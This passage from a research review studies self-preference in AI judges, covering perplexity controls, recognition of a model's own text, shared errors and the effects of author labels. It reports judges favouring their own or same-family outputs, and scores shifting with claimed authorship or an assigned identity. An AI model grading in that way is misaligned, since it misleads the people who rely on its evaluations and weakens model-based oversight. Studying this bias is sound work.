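|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.79 | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| IFEval | 1.11 | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |

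Pombal and colleagues read the ratios of 1.48 and 1.03 as evidence that self-preference survives a control for perplexity. The LiveCodeBench result supports this, since its 95% interval runs from 1.10 to 2.61. However, that average is heavily influenced by one judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which had a ratio of 5.97, while the other eight average only 1.27. The HealthBench result adds little, because these nine judges showed almost no self-preference there even before the control. On IFEval, the small excess disappears in the lowest-perplexity group, as the familiarity explanation predicts.

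### Why perplexity groups are a weak control

Outputs within each of the four groups can still differ in familiarity. A judge's own outputs make up one twelfth of the total and each group holds a quarter, so they could all fit in the most predictable third of the lowest-perplexity group. If that group covered perplexities from 1.2 to 2.0, for example, the judge's own outputs might average 1.3 and the others 1.8. The judge's own outputs would still be more familiar to it than the others in the group, so some of the 1.48 could be due to familiarity.

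A judge's own outputs rarely fall into the other three groups, so the results there can't settle the question. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio is 17.63 in the third group, with an interval from 0 to 44.17, and exactly 0 in the fourth.

A stricter control would pair each of the judge's outputs with another model's output that has almost the same perplexity under the judge. Few such pairs may exist, though, because other models seldom write text that is as predictable to the judge as its own.

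Output length may also influence self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for all twelve judges rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of their own outputs to 5.32 for the longest quarter. Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer outputs are harder to evaluate. On HealthBench the rise was much smaller, from 0.96 to 1.10, and on IFEval there was no steady trend.

### Does the recognition split favour recognition?

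The LiveCodeBench row shows the clearest contrast. Judges were much more lenient toward their own code than toward other models' code when they recognised it as their own (a ratio of 1.88), but stricter when they didn't (0.72). Pombal and colleagues take this as support for the recognition hypothesis of Panickssery's group.

Apparent quality could produce the same contrast. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* found that models claim text as their own partly because they judge it to be good. A judge shown its own faulty code may say "I wrote this" because the code looks competent, and mark a failed test as passed for the same reason. Code with an obvious bug would get "no" on both questions. Sorting by recognition would then amount to sorting by how convincing the code is, and we would expect one ratio above the average and one below it.

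Sorting other models' code by whether the judge claims to have written it would test this. If judges are just as lenient toward code they wrongly claim, actual authorship isn't needed for the leniency. This result wouldn't show whether the cause was the code's apparent quality or a mistaken belief about authorship, but controlling for how convincing the code looks to other judges could help separate the two.

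### Familiarity as a rival or as a cue

Familiarity and recognition need not compete. Like wordiness, predictability might be the cue by which a judge recognises its own text.

An editor could rewrite another model's summary, without changing its quality, until the judge finds it exactly as predictable as its own. The two summaries should then score the same if the judge simply prefers predictable text. They should also score the same if the judge favours its own writing but recognises it by its predictability, because it would mistake the rewritten summary for its own. The judge's own summary should keep an advantage only if the judge recognises its writing by other features, such as a phrase it often uses that is missing from the rewritten summary.

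Two of these three accounts therefore fit the finding that judges treated their own and other models' answers alike at equal perplexity. As with wordy summaries, researchers could tell those two apart by giving the judge good evidence that another model wrote the text, because only a simple preference for predictable text would persist. Wataoka and colleagues gave their judges no such evidence.

Models have an internal signal that could act as such a cue. Large chat models show confidence when reading their own text partly because an internal measure of surprise is low. G. and Lindsey tracked this effect through the training of one model, OLMo-3 32B. The effect was absent in the base model, and after the first stage of chat training it appeared only when the text was in the assistant's turn. After training on preferences between answers, it also appeared in the user's turn, where a judge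 normally reads the text it has to grade.

But the earlier evidence from prefilled text and from Llama 3 8B gives little sign that models use this signal when asked about authorship. Familiarity also can't explain every effect of authorship on scores because, as *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* points out, a label can change a text's score even when the words stay the same.

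### Tests that change or match predictability

Mahbub and Feng's paraphrasing experiment comes close to the imagined test. Putting the rival's answer into the judge's own words should have made it more predictable to the judge and reduced self-preference, but harmful self-preference rose. This is only moderate evidence against familiarity as the whole explanation, because the researchers didn't measure perplexity and can't confirm that the perplexity gap between the two answers narrowed.

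In another of their experiments, each judge wrote an explanation for its rival's correct answer, and the rival wrote one for the judge's wrong answer. The judge's own wording therefore supported an answer it had not originally chosen. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct answer when they had written the explanation for it themselves, while the two weaker judges became less likely to. Familiar wording could explain the stronger judges' behaviour, but so could the quality of the explanations, since a stronger model probably argues more persuasively than its rival.

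*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyses an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models each wrote descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. The same models then chose between each of these descriptions and one written by a person. If predictability drives their choices, they should prefer model-written text in general, and their own text most of all.

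The models preferred model-written text to human-written text, but showed no clear extra preference for their own. For product descriptions, every model chose GPT-4's over the human ones at least 77% of the time, while human judges chose GPT-4's 36% of the time. Models chose their own product descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' 77.5% of the time. The advantage for a model's own text across all three kinds of text was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6), after adjusting for how appealing each author was and how much each judge liked model-written text.

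Żatuchin estimates that the experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point advantage, but it provides little evidence about advantages of three points or less. The experiment did not measure perplexity either. If all five models find human text much less predictable than any model's text, the extra familiarity of a model's own writing may hardly matter. The result therefore fits a shared preference for model-written text better than a strong preference for the text each judge finds most predictable.

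*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of language bias, controlled for perplexity when examining how the judge M-Prometheus-14B chose between correct and incorrect answers in different languages. The judge's preference had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log perplexity, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English. The study isn't about authorship, but it shows that an apparent preference for familiar text can persist when perplexity is held constant.

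Awuni and colleagues note that no experiment has varied predictability while keeping quality fixed. Researchers could write many paraphrases of one answer, keep those that people rate equally, and then choose two, one more predictable to one judge and the other more predictable to a second judge. If predictability drives verdicts, each judge should prefer the version that is more predictable to it, even though neither judge wrote either version.

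Such an experiment would isolate the effect of wording, but in ordinary grading the content of an answer also affects its perplexity. A judge that misread "could take until spring" as a fixed date would assign low perplexity to "closed until spring" and would also judge the statement to be true.

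## Does a judge favour answers that share its beliefs and errors?

The shared-standards explanation of self-preference is that the same beliefs, tastes and errors shape both what a model writes and how it judges. For example, a model that has misread an article will probably misread it again when it grades a summary of that article. A summary with the same mistake then scores well because it matches the judge's misreading. This can happen even if the judge does not favour predictable wording and cannot tell who wrote the summary.

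### A misremembered fact

Suppose a model is asked what year the Channel Tunnel opened, and it answers 1992 on 80% of tries and 1994, the right answer, on the other 20%. In that limited sense, it believes the date is 1992. One instance of the model writes "1992" and a different model writes "1994". A second instance of the first model then chooses between the two answers without being told who wrote them. If it answers the question afresh and picks the answer that matches, it will pick "1992" 80% of the time, and a researcher would record a harmful self-preference of 80%.

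The same judge would pick "1992" just as often if a third model had written it. If the first instance had written "1994" instead, the second would usually reject that answer in favour of someone else's "1992". On this explanation, a judge's leniency depends on an answer's content, regardless of who wrote it. A judge that favoured its own writing as such would be lenient towards its own answer whether that answer was "1992" or "1994".

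Judges seem to rely on their own beliefs even when they have a reference answer to grade against. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this by replacing the reference answer in the judge's instructions with a different one. Judges graded almost as accurately as with the original reference when the new one agreed with their beliefs, but less accurately when it contradicted them. Since they could evidently follow the grading procedure, the conflict with their beliefs probably caused the drop in accuracy.

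Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how shared errors affect test scores by replacing the answer key of a multiple-choice test with one model's answers and marking the other models against it. Suppose the test has 100 questions with four options each. The judge, whose answers serve as the key, gets 80 right and another model gets 60 right. Both are right on 55 questions and both are wrong on 15. If they choose the same wrong option on 9 of those 15, the judge will mark 55 + 9 = 64 of the other model's answers as correct, which is 4 too many. A copy of the judge that gave identical answers would score 100, which is 20 too many, even though the marking doesn't depend on who wrote the answers.

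When scoring real answers, judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, in some cases especially models from the judge's own company. They also marked down models more accurate than themselves, because a judge can't reward a right answer to a question it gets wrong.

### How often models make the same mistakes

On one public leaderboard with 71 models, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

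Agreement above chance is only weak evidence of shared origins, though. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options plausible, so models will tend to choose some of the same ones however they were trained. Differences between pairs of models are better evidence. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. Agreement was also higher when both models were accurate, even if they came from different companies.

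Models also share mistakes when they grade. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. On the 84 items where one decision model was most confidently wrong, language models repeated its wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected from their verdicts on similar items. Some of this agreement may come from mislabelled items, on which good judges would all appear to make the same error.

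Shared errors make a panel of judges less informative than its size suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for the effective number of independent judges, with $n$ judges and an average correlation of $\rho$, is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

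This matches the researchers' estimate that the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Replacing a model's judgment of itself with a vote by other models therefore removes less of the problem than it seems to.

### Similar models get higher scores

If shared errors raise scores, a judge should favour any model that makes the same mistakes as it does. Testing this requires a measure of similarity that doesn't simply reward accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) that corrects for this:

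$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models pick the same option, averaged over questions. If $p_1(o_i)$ and $p_2(o_i)$ are the probabilities they give to option $i$, the chance on one question is the sum of $p_1(o_i)\,p_2(o_i)$ over all the options. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. For questions with $k$ options, it is:

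$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1 \bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{k-1}$$

where $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The first term covers agreement on right answers and the second covers agreement on wrong ones. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy predicts.

In the example with 100 questions, the two models gave the same answer 64 times, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.64. (This treats each model as certain of its answer.) The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.6 + (0.2 × 0.4)/3, or about 0.507. CAPA is then (0.64 − 0.507)/(1 − 0.507) = 0.27.

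Part of that score comes from the two models being right on the same questions. They were both right on 55 questions, compared with the 48 expected for unrelated models, perhaps because they found the same questions easy. If their wrong answers had matched only as often as expected by chance, on 5 questions instead of 9, CAPA would still be 0.19.

Goel and colleagues used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering 14 subjects. They posed each question to 39 models twice, once with multiple-choice options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong using only their own knowledge. A model's score from a judge is the share of its answers that the judge marked right.

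Scores rose with similarity for all nine judges, with an average correlation of 0.84. But more accurate models deserve higher scores, and they also tend to be more similar to a capable judge. The researchers therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how two quantities vary together once a third is held fixed. For score $s$, similarity $k$ and accuracy $a$:

$$r_{sk \cdot a} = \frac{r_{sk} - r_{sa}\,r_{ka}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sa}^2)(1-r_{ka}^2)}}$$

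In a hypothetical case where score and similarity correlate at 0.84, and accuracy correlates at 0.85 with score and 0.80 with similarity, the partial correlation between score and similarity, controlling for accuracy, is 0.16/0.316, or about 0.51. The actual partial correlations ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B, and all were statistically significant. For eight of the nine judges, the analysis covers 38 models rather than 39, apparently because it leaves out the judge itself. Recognising their own text therefore can't explain the result for those judges.

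Differences in answer quality may still explain part of the effect. The accuracy figures come from multiple-choice questions, but the judges graded free-text answers, and the chat versions of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 did unusually well on free text. Five of the nine judges belong to those families. Such a judge would give models from its own family higher scores than their multiple-choice accuracy predicts, and some of the difference would be deserved. This weakens an example the researchers use to introduce their result, in which Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B had the lower multiple-choice accuracy (41% against 51%). Part of that reversal may come from Qwen2.5-7B's better free-text answers.

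The researchers also say they haven't established causation. To do so, they would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a good method for that.

Goel and colleagues then tested whether similarity changes as models improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models had higher CAPA scores on both tests they used. Kim's group found the same trend by counting matching wrong answers, so the rise is unlikely to come only from shared right answers. The cause is unclear, and both studies use models from 2025 or earlier. If the trend continues, a judge from another company will become a less independent check.

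### Family preference without self-judging

Awuni and colleagues found that judges favoured answers from their own model families by an average of 6.7 percentage points, even though no judge graded its own answers. The obvious way to calculate this preference gives misleading results for individual families.

That calculation takes one judge and compares its support for its own family with its support for the other three. But if its family writes the best answers, even an impartial judge will appear biased. The researchers instead took one family's answers and compared the support they received from different judges. They wrote the support from judge $j$ for family $c$ as:

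$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here $b_c$ is the average quality of family $c$'s answers, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support that judge $j$ gives them. Differences in $b_c$ affect the result when we compare families under one judge, but $b_c$ cancels when we compare judges on the same family.

In the table below, each judge's support for the four families adds up to 200%, so the last column can be calculated from the first column of figures. For example, the Yi judge's support for Yi's answers was 49.7%, which leaves an average of 50.1% for the other three families.

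| Family | Support from own-family judge | Average support from other judges | Advantage, same answers | Advantage, same judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |

The Qwen and Yi judges gave their own families the same advantage. Their figures in the last column differ because most judges rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly, which is why the obvious calculation makes the Qwen judge look strongly biased and the Yi judge impartial.

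The preference also remained after controlling for human judgments. Two annotators compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing who wrote them and agreed on 266. Adding their verdicts to the regression barely changed the family effect, from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. Because the annotators' agreement was limited, their verdicts are a weak control for small differences in quality.

Inconsistent judging may have hidden some of the preference. On 55.4% of pairs, a judge changed its choice when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, and they counted those pairs as ties. Among the remaining pairs, the family advantage was 21.1 points. But dropping the ties changes the mix of questions and gives more weight to the more consistent judges, so this figure isn't a better estimate of the true effect.

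The study excludes recognition of the judge's own text, but a judge may still recognise its family. The Claude models that Desai and colleagues tested were far better at naming the laboratory behind a text than the exact model version, so a judge could mistake an answer from another model in its family for its own. The study also does not show which standards a family shares. The prompts were open-ended and had no answer key, so the preference may reflect shared tastes as much as shared errors. A broad measure of similarity in style and meaning did not predict the judges' choices, but it would miss details such as the use of lists or cautious phrasing.

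### Disguising the judge's answer

Mahbub and Feng replaced two words of a judge's answer with synonyms, changing the explanation but not the chosen option. A judge that believed option C was right still saw its own answer recommending C. The change should therefore have left the shared belief intact, and most of the harmful self-preference remained.

The table shows four judges that the researchers added to their original five. The first pair of columns shows how often each judge chose its own wrong answer over a correct one. The second pair shows how often it correctly identified its own answer, across all questions.

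| Judge | Chose own wrong answer: before | After | Recognised own answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.7% | 68.6% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Wording evidently matters, since harmful self-preference fell for all four judges. But it fell by only 3 to 7 percentage points, and three of the judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Shared belief could explain much of the remaining self-preference. Recognition could too, because these judges lost little of their ability to recognise their own answers.

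Disguising the answers can also make a judge less accurate. Across all questions with one correct answer, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 2.8 points, although six of the nine judges became more accurate, including Llama-3.1-8B by 5.4 points. DeepSeek-V3's own answer was the correct one in about 66% of its comparisons, so making it choose its own answer less often can easily lose more correct verdicts than it gains.

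Recognition and harmful self-preference both rose when judges rewrote competing models' answers in their own words. Mahbub and Feng concluded that once style no longer separates the answers, "shared belief" replaces stylistic recognition as the source of self-preference.

### Is shared belief the right reading?

Shared belief explains why self-preference persists after paraphrasing, but it doesn't by itself explain why it rises. Suppose a judge's preference for its own answer, in log-odds, is the sum of a style advantage of 0.4 and a belief advantage of 0.6. It would choose its own answer with probability $\sigma(1.0)$ = 0.73. If paraphrasing removes the style advantage and leaves the belief advantage unchanged, the probability should fall to $\sigma(0.6)$ = 0.65, and it could rise only if something else also changed.

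Judges may give more weight to their beliefs when the wording no longer helps them choose, which is roughly what Mahbub and Feng propose. Alternatively, the rewriting may have weakened the rival's case. A judge that thinks the rival's answer is wrong may write a poor argument for it, and a weak model may spoil a stronger model's explanation whatever it believes. The human check on quality covered the synonym swaps. Judges with no answer of their own in the comparison could test whether the rewriting weakened the case by comparing the rival's original explanation with the rewritten one.

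The rewriting may also have left stylistic differences. The judge wrote its own explanation directly from the passage, whereas its rewrite had to follow the rival's points and probably their order. Although both texts have some of the judge's style, it could still recognise the one that was entirely its own work, so the rise in recognition doesn't have to come from belief.

The recognition scores are also hard to interpret because a judge can pick out its own answer by agreeing with it, without detecting any mark of authorship. If it would have said C, it can sensibly, and often correctly, infer that the answer recommending C is its own. The models Davidson and colleagues tested may have made a similar inference from quality, since the order in which they claimed one another's answers resembled the models' ranking on MMLU, with GPT-4 the clear exception.

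The link between recognition and preference could arise solely because a judge infers that it wrote the answers it agrees with. Suppose a judge still believes its own wrong answer in 70% of harmful cases. When it does, it picks that answer 90% of the time, both when asked which answer is correct and when asked which one it wrote. When it has changed its mind, it picks that answer 10% of the time on both questions. Its choices on the two questions would have a correlation of 0.60, close to the 0.63 that Mahbub and Feng measured.

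Their instructions ask the judge which answer is correct, so a judge that picks the answer it believes is following them, even when it is mistaken. The researchers accept this, and write that eliminating self-preference completely would mean separating a judge's decisions from its beliefs about what is correct. They suggest trying instead to stop judges from relying too heavily on their prior beliefs.

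One of their results suggests that belief is not the only cause. The three stronger judges moved towards an option they had originally rejected when it came with an explanation they had written, so something about the explanation outweighed their earlier answer.

### What an answer with the same content can isolate

A researcher can separate the effect of belief from that of authorship by finding another model that made the same mistake. If the judge wrote "1992", it compares its own "1992" and another model's "1992" with the same correct answer, so the author changes while the conclusion stays the same. If the judge prefers its own "1992" no more than the other model's, authorship had no measurable effect, and the shared conclusion is enough to explain the error.

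The proxy control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* is looser, since it requires only that the judge's answer and the proxy's both lose to the same correct answer. With this control on Mahbub and Feng's task, Llama-4-Scout preferred its own wrong answers to the proxies' by about 6 to 8 percentage points, while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B preferred the proxies' wrong answers. On a question with four options, the proxy may have chosen a different wrong option from the judge, so Llama-4-Scout could have preferred its own answers because it agreed with the option they gave.

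Even a proxy with the same final answer may differ in its reasoning. One model might reach "1992" by misremembering the opening and another by confusing it with another date, so a judge that favours its own version may find that reasoning more convincing. It could also favour that version because it finds the wording predictable or recognises the answer as its own.

If the control shows no excess, actual authorship didn't matter, but the judge's belief about authorship still could have. A judge that infers authorship from agreement will take another model's "1992" for its own. If it also favours text it believes is its own, it will favour both versions equally, and the control will show no difference.

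This kind of check also covers only questions where two models made the same mistake. These are likely to include the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, which a judge might accept even if it had never given them itself. Judges that usually answer the question correctly could be used for comparison. If they accept "1992" just as often, the answer is persuasive in general, but if they reject it, the first judge more likely accepted it because of its own belief.

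Researchers could measure the judge's belief directly by asking it the question many times, each time in a fresh conversation with no answers to compare. If the shared-standards explanation is right, a judge that gives "1992" on 80% of tries should accept that answer more often than a judge that gives it on 40%, whoever wrote it. Researchers could then test whether it also matters who the judge thinks wrote the answer by keeping the answer the same and changing only the name attached to it.

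## What happens when a judge is told who wrote the text?

When only the name attached to a text changes, any change in the text's score must come from the stated author. Panickssery and colleagues tried this with their news summaries, putting the source in brackets after each one, first correctly and then with the two names swapped. The table shows each judge's average preference for the summary it had actually written, with correct labels, swapped labels and no labels.

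| Judge and dataset | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XSUM | 0.705 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 0.912 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 0.582 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 0.431 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2, XSUM | 0.511 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2, CNN/DailyMail | 0.505 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On XSUM, GPT-4 favoured whichever summary had its name on it, so swapping the names reversed its preference. GPT-3.5's preference also reversed, but barely. On CNN/DailyMail, the swap made little difference to either model. Adding labels greatly raised Llama 2's preference for its own summaries whichever name they carried, so it can't have been responding to the names. The paper doesn't explain what else changed.

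Correct labels hardly changed GPT-4's self-preference score on XSUM, while swapped labels cut it by more than half. An experiment that uses only correct labels can therefore miss a judge's sensitivity to labels. Correct labels may have had little effect because GPT-4 already recognised many of its own summaries, but its recognition score of 0.672 on XSUM only weakly supports this explanation.

An author's name can also indicate both who wrote the text and how capable the writer is. From the label "GPT-4's summary", GPT-4 may infer that the text is its own, or just that a capable model wrote it.

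### Judging choices instead of prose

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* avoids both model names and generated wording. The researchers gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a list of 200 one-sentence constraints on a story's events, style, characters and setting, and asked each to choose the 20 most useful for writing a single story. Each model did this 30 times, and the judges graded the resulting 300 sets of constraints without any stories being written.

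Every sentence came from the same list, so no set contained its author's own phrasing, but the models still chose differently. Two random sets of 20 constraints share about two on average, while two sets chosen by GPT-5.5 typically shared about 11. A simple classifier that guessed a set's author from the five most similar sets was right 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Each judge scored all 300 sets three times without labels, for 9,000 runs in total. The judges gave scores from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (whether the constraints depend on one another) and "tellability" (whether the story would be worth telling). Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores than other models' sets. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly.

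To separate favouritism from good choices, the researchers fitted a mixed model, a regression that estimates a separate adjustment for each judge, each author and each set:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{own set}] + u_{\text{judge}} + u_{\text{author}} + u_{\text{set}} + \epsilon$$

Here $u_{\text{judge}}$ is how generous the judge is, $u_{\text{author}}$ is how good the author's sets are in general, $u_{\text{set}}$ is how good this set is, and $\epsilon$ is random error. $\beta_S$ is the bonus that judges give their own sets. If the average score is 4.5, a judge that is 0.5 more generous than average should give 5.4 to a set by an author whose work is 0.4 better than average. If the judge wrote that set itself, only a score above 5.4 would count towards the bonus.

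With all ten judges, the bonus for a judge's own sets was 0.181 points. Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, it was 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06. In every dimension, those two judges gave one of two neighbouring scores in at least 81% of their ratings, so they barely distinguished good sets from bad ones. A judge like that can look biased towards its own sets. For example, if it gives every set a 6 and the other judges rate its sets half a point below average, the statistical model predicts that it will also rate them half a point lower, and the missing deduction is counted as a bonus.

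The 0.003 average depends on dropping two judges. When the researchers kept all ten and let the bonus vary by judge, the average bonus was no longer statistically significant, but the bonuses had a standard deviation of 0.41 points across judges. Some judges may therefore favour their own sets while others mark them down.

The result also doesn't show that judges are impartial about ordinary text. Self-preference may depend on wording, either because the judge finds the wording familiar or because it recognises its own style. If so, self-preference should disappear when all the sentences come from a shared list.

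### "Your own selection"

For the second experiment, the researchers looked for pairs of sets, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had rated almost equally in the blind runs. The overall scores had to be within 0.25 points of each other, and the scores on each dimension within one point. They found 40 pairs for each judge.

The judge then saw one set at a time. The prompt described it either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", and each description was true for half of the sets. With three repetitions, this made 4,800 runs. These were the average scores:

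| Who really chose the set | Described as the judge's own | Described as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

In the regression, the label added 0.43 points and true authorship added 0.02, which was not statistically significant. The label had almost the same effect on both kinds of set.

The researchers chose sets that the judge had rated equally, and they use the 0.02 to check that this matching worked. It is not a second finding that judges ignore true authorship, because the matching would hide a bias from the blind runs. If a judge had overrated its own sets by half a point in those runs, they would have been paired with sets that deserved half a point more, and the comparison would not have shown the bias. Only the 9,000 blind runs provide evidence about unlabelled self-preference.

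All ten judges scored sets described as their own higher than sets described as another model's. Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised the "own" sets and lowered the "other" sets. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised only the "own" sets, by 0.28 and 0.44 points respectively, while GPT-5.5 lowered only the "other" sets, by 0.34. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered the "other" sets more. Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label added 0.15 points and the "other" label removed 0.28, so the penalty for "other" sets made up about two thirds of the label effect.

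The researchers repeated the test with 90 research proposals written by the same ten models, after another model had rewritten them all in a similar style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.196 points, the novelty score by 0.244 and the excitement score by 0.206. As a share of the scale, the overall effect was about a third as large as with the story sets.

Feasibility scores fell by 0.116 points. A judge that simply marked its "own" work generously would have raised them too. Perhaps a proposal that seems more novel also seems harder to carry out, but the study doesn't test this.

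### What else a label conveys

The penalty for the label "another language model" may come from the mention of a language model rather than from the text being someone else's. The other label doesn't mention a language model, and judges seem to rate a text lower when its label does.

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one small incident in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own versions. Thirteen models then chose which of two passages better matched the intended style. Without labels, they chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time. They chose it 29.8% of the time with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels, a difference of 34.3 percentage points. For 556 human participants, the difference between correct and swapped labels was 13.7 points.

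A similar gap appeared when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and when they said "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain the result. In a second experiment, 14 models judged versions written by all 14, and they marked down work labelled as AI-generated whichever model had written it. If these judges had favoured AI writing, the AI label should have helped. Researchers could add a third label that attributes the set to a person, to find out how much of the penalty in the story experiment has the same cause.

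Model names have reputations too. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write blog posts for the same ten titles. The three models then chose the best post for each title when the posts had no labels, correct labels, or one of two sets of false labels.

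Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time without labels, only 11.3% when they were labeled with its own name, and 51.4% when they were labeled with Claude's. Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time without labels, 60% when they were labeled with its own name, and only 18.5% when they were labeled with Gemini's.

Gemini judged against posts labelled as its own, which suggests that the judges shared a ranking of the three models, with Claude at the top and Gemini at the bottom. If Claude had been the only judge, the results would have looked like clear evidence of self-preference. Saraf and colleagues write that judges in the first false-label condition consistently favoured what they believed to be their own work, but in their figures Gemini favoured posts labelled as Claude's, and Claude chose posts labelled as ChatGPT's 54% of the time. The study used only ten titles and no significance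 tests, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Labels can also create expectations about what an author ought to say, and telling a model that it wrote a text doesn't always raise the score it gives. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics, each under ten conditions that named various authors or none. When the researchers told a model that it had written a statement, whether or not this was true, average agreement fell for three of the models and rose slightly for the fourth, o3-mini.

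The most striking example is a statement by Grok 2 in favour of Taiwan's independence. DeepSeek Reasoner gave it 50% agreement when no author was named. When the researchers attributed it to DeepSeek itself, agreement fell to 0%, and DeepSeek objected that the position contradicted the One-China policy. It gave a similar statement 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". In both cases, the judge seems to have assessed whether the view suited the named author. If so, telling a model that it wrote a text can make it judge the text more strictly, because it applies what it has learned about what it should say.

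### Does the judge know its own name?

A named label can trigger self-preference only if the judge knows which name is its own. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) discovered by accident that a model may not know this. They gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "love" and "war", and told them to write one of two model names after each. A model scores 1 if it puts its own name after every pleasant word and its rival's after every unpleasant one, and 0.5 if it has no preference.

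GPT-4o scored 0.98 against Gemini and 0.90 against Claude on the public website, but only 0.53 and 0.51 through the API, the interface that programs use. The researchers suspected that the website's hidden instructions identify the model as ChatGPT, while through the API it has to guess. When asked through the API which version of Claude they were, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both readily answered Claude 2.0.

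The researchers then told the judge its identity in a single line of instructions. GPT-4o scored 0.94 in favour of GPT over Gemini when told it was ChatGPT, and 0.002 when told it was Gemini. The preference even moved to "Kingo", an invented model with no reputation. Mentioning a name wasn't enough to produce the effect, since the instruction "You are not ChatGPT" often strengthened the preference for the rival.

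Assigned identities also affected ratings. In one test, GPT-4o rated the safety of a hospital chatbot on a seven-point scale. When told in its instructions that it was ChatGPT, it gave 4.77 to a chatbot running on GPT and 4.61 to one running on Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it gave the GPT chatbot 4.57 and the Gemini chatbot 5.12. Across tests with chatbots, security software and job candidates who had praised one model or another, the models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons.

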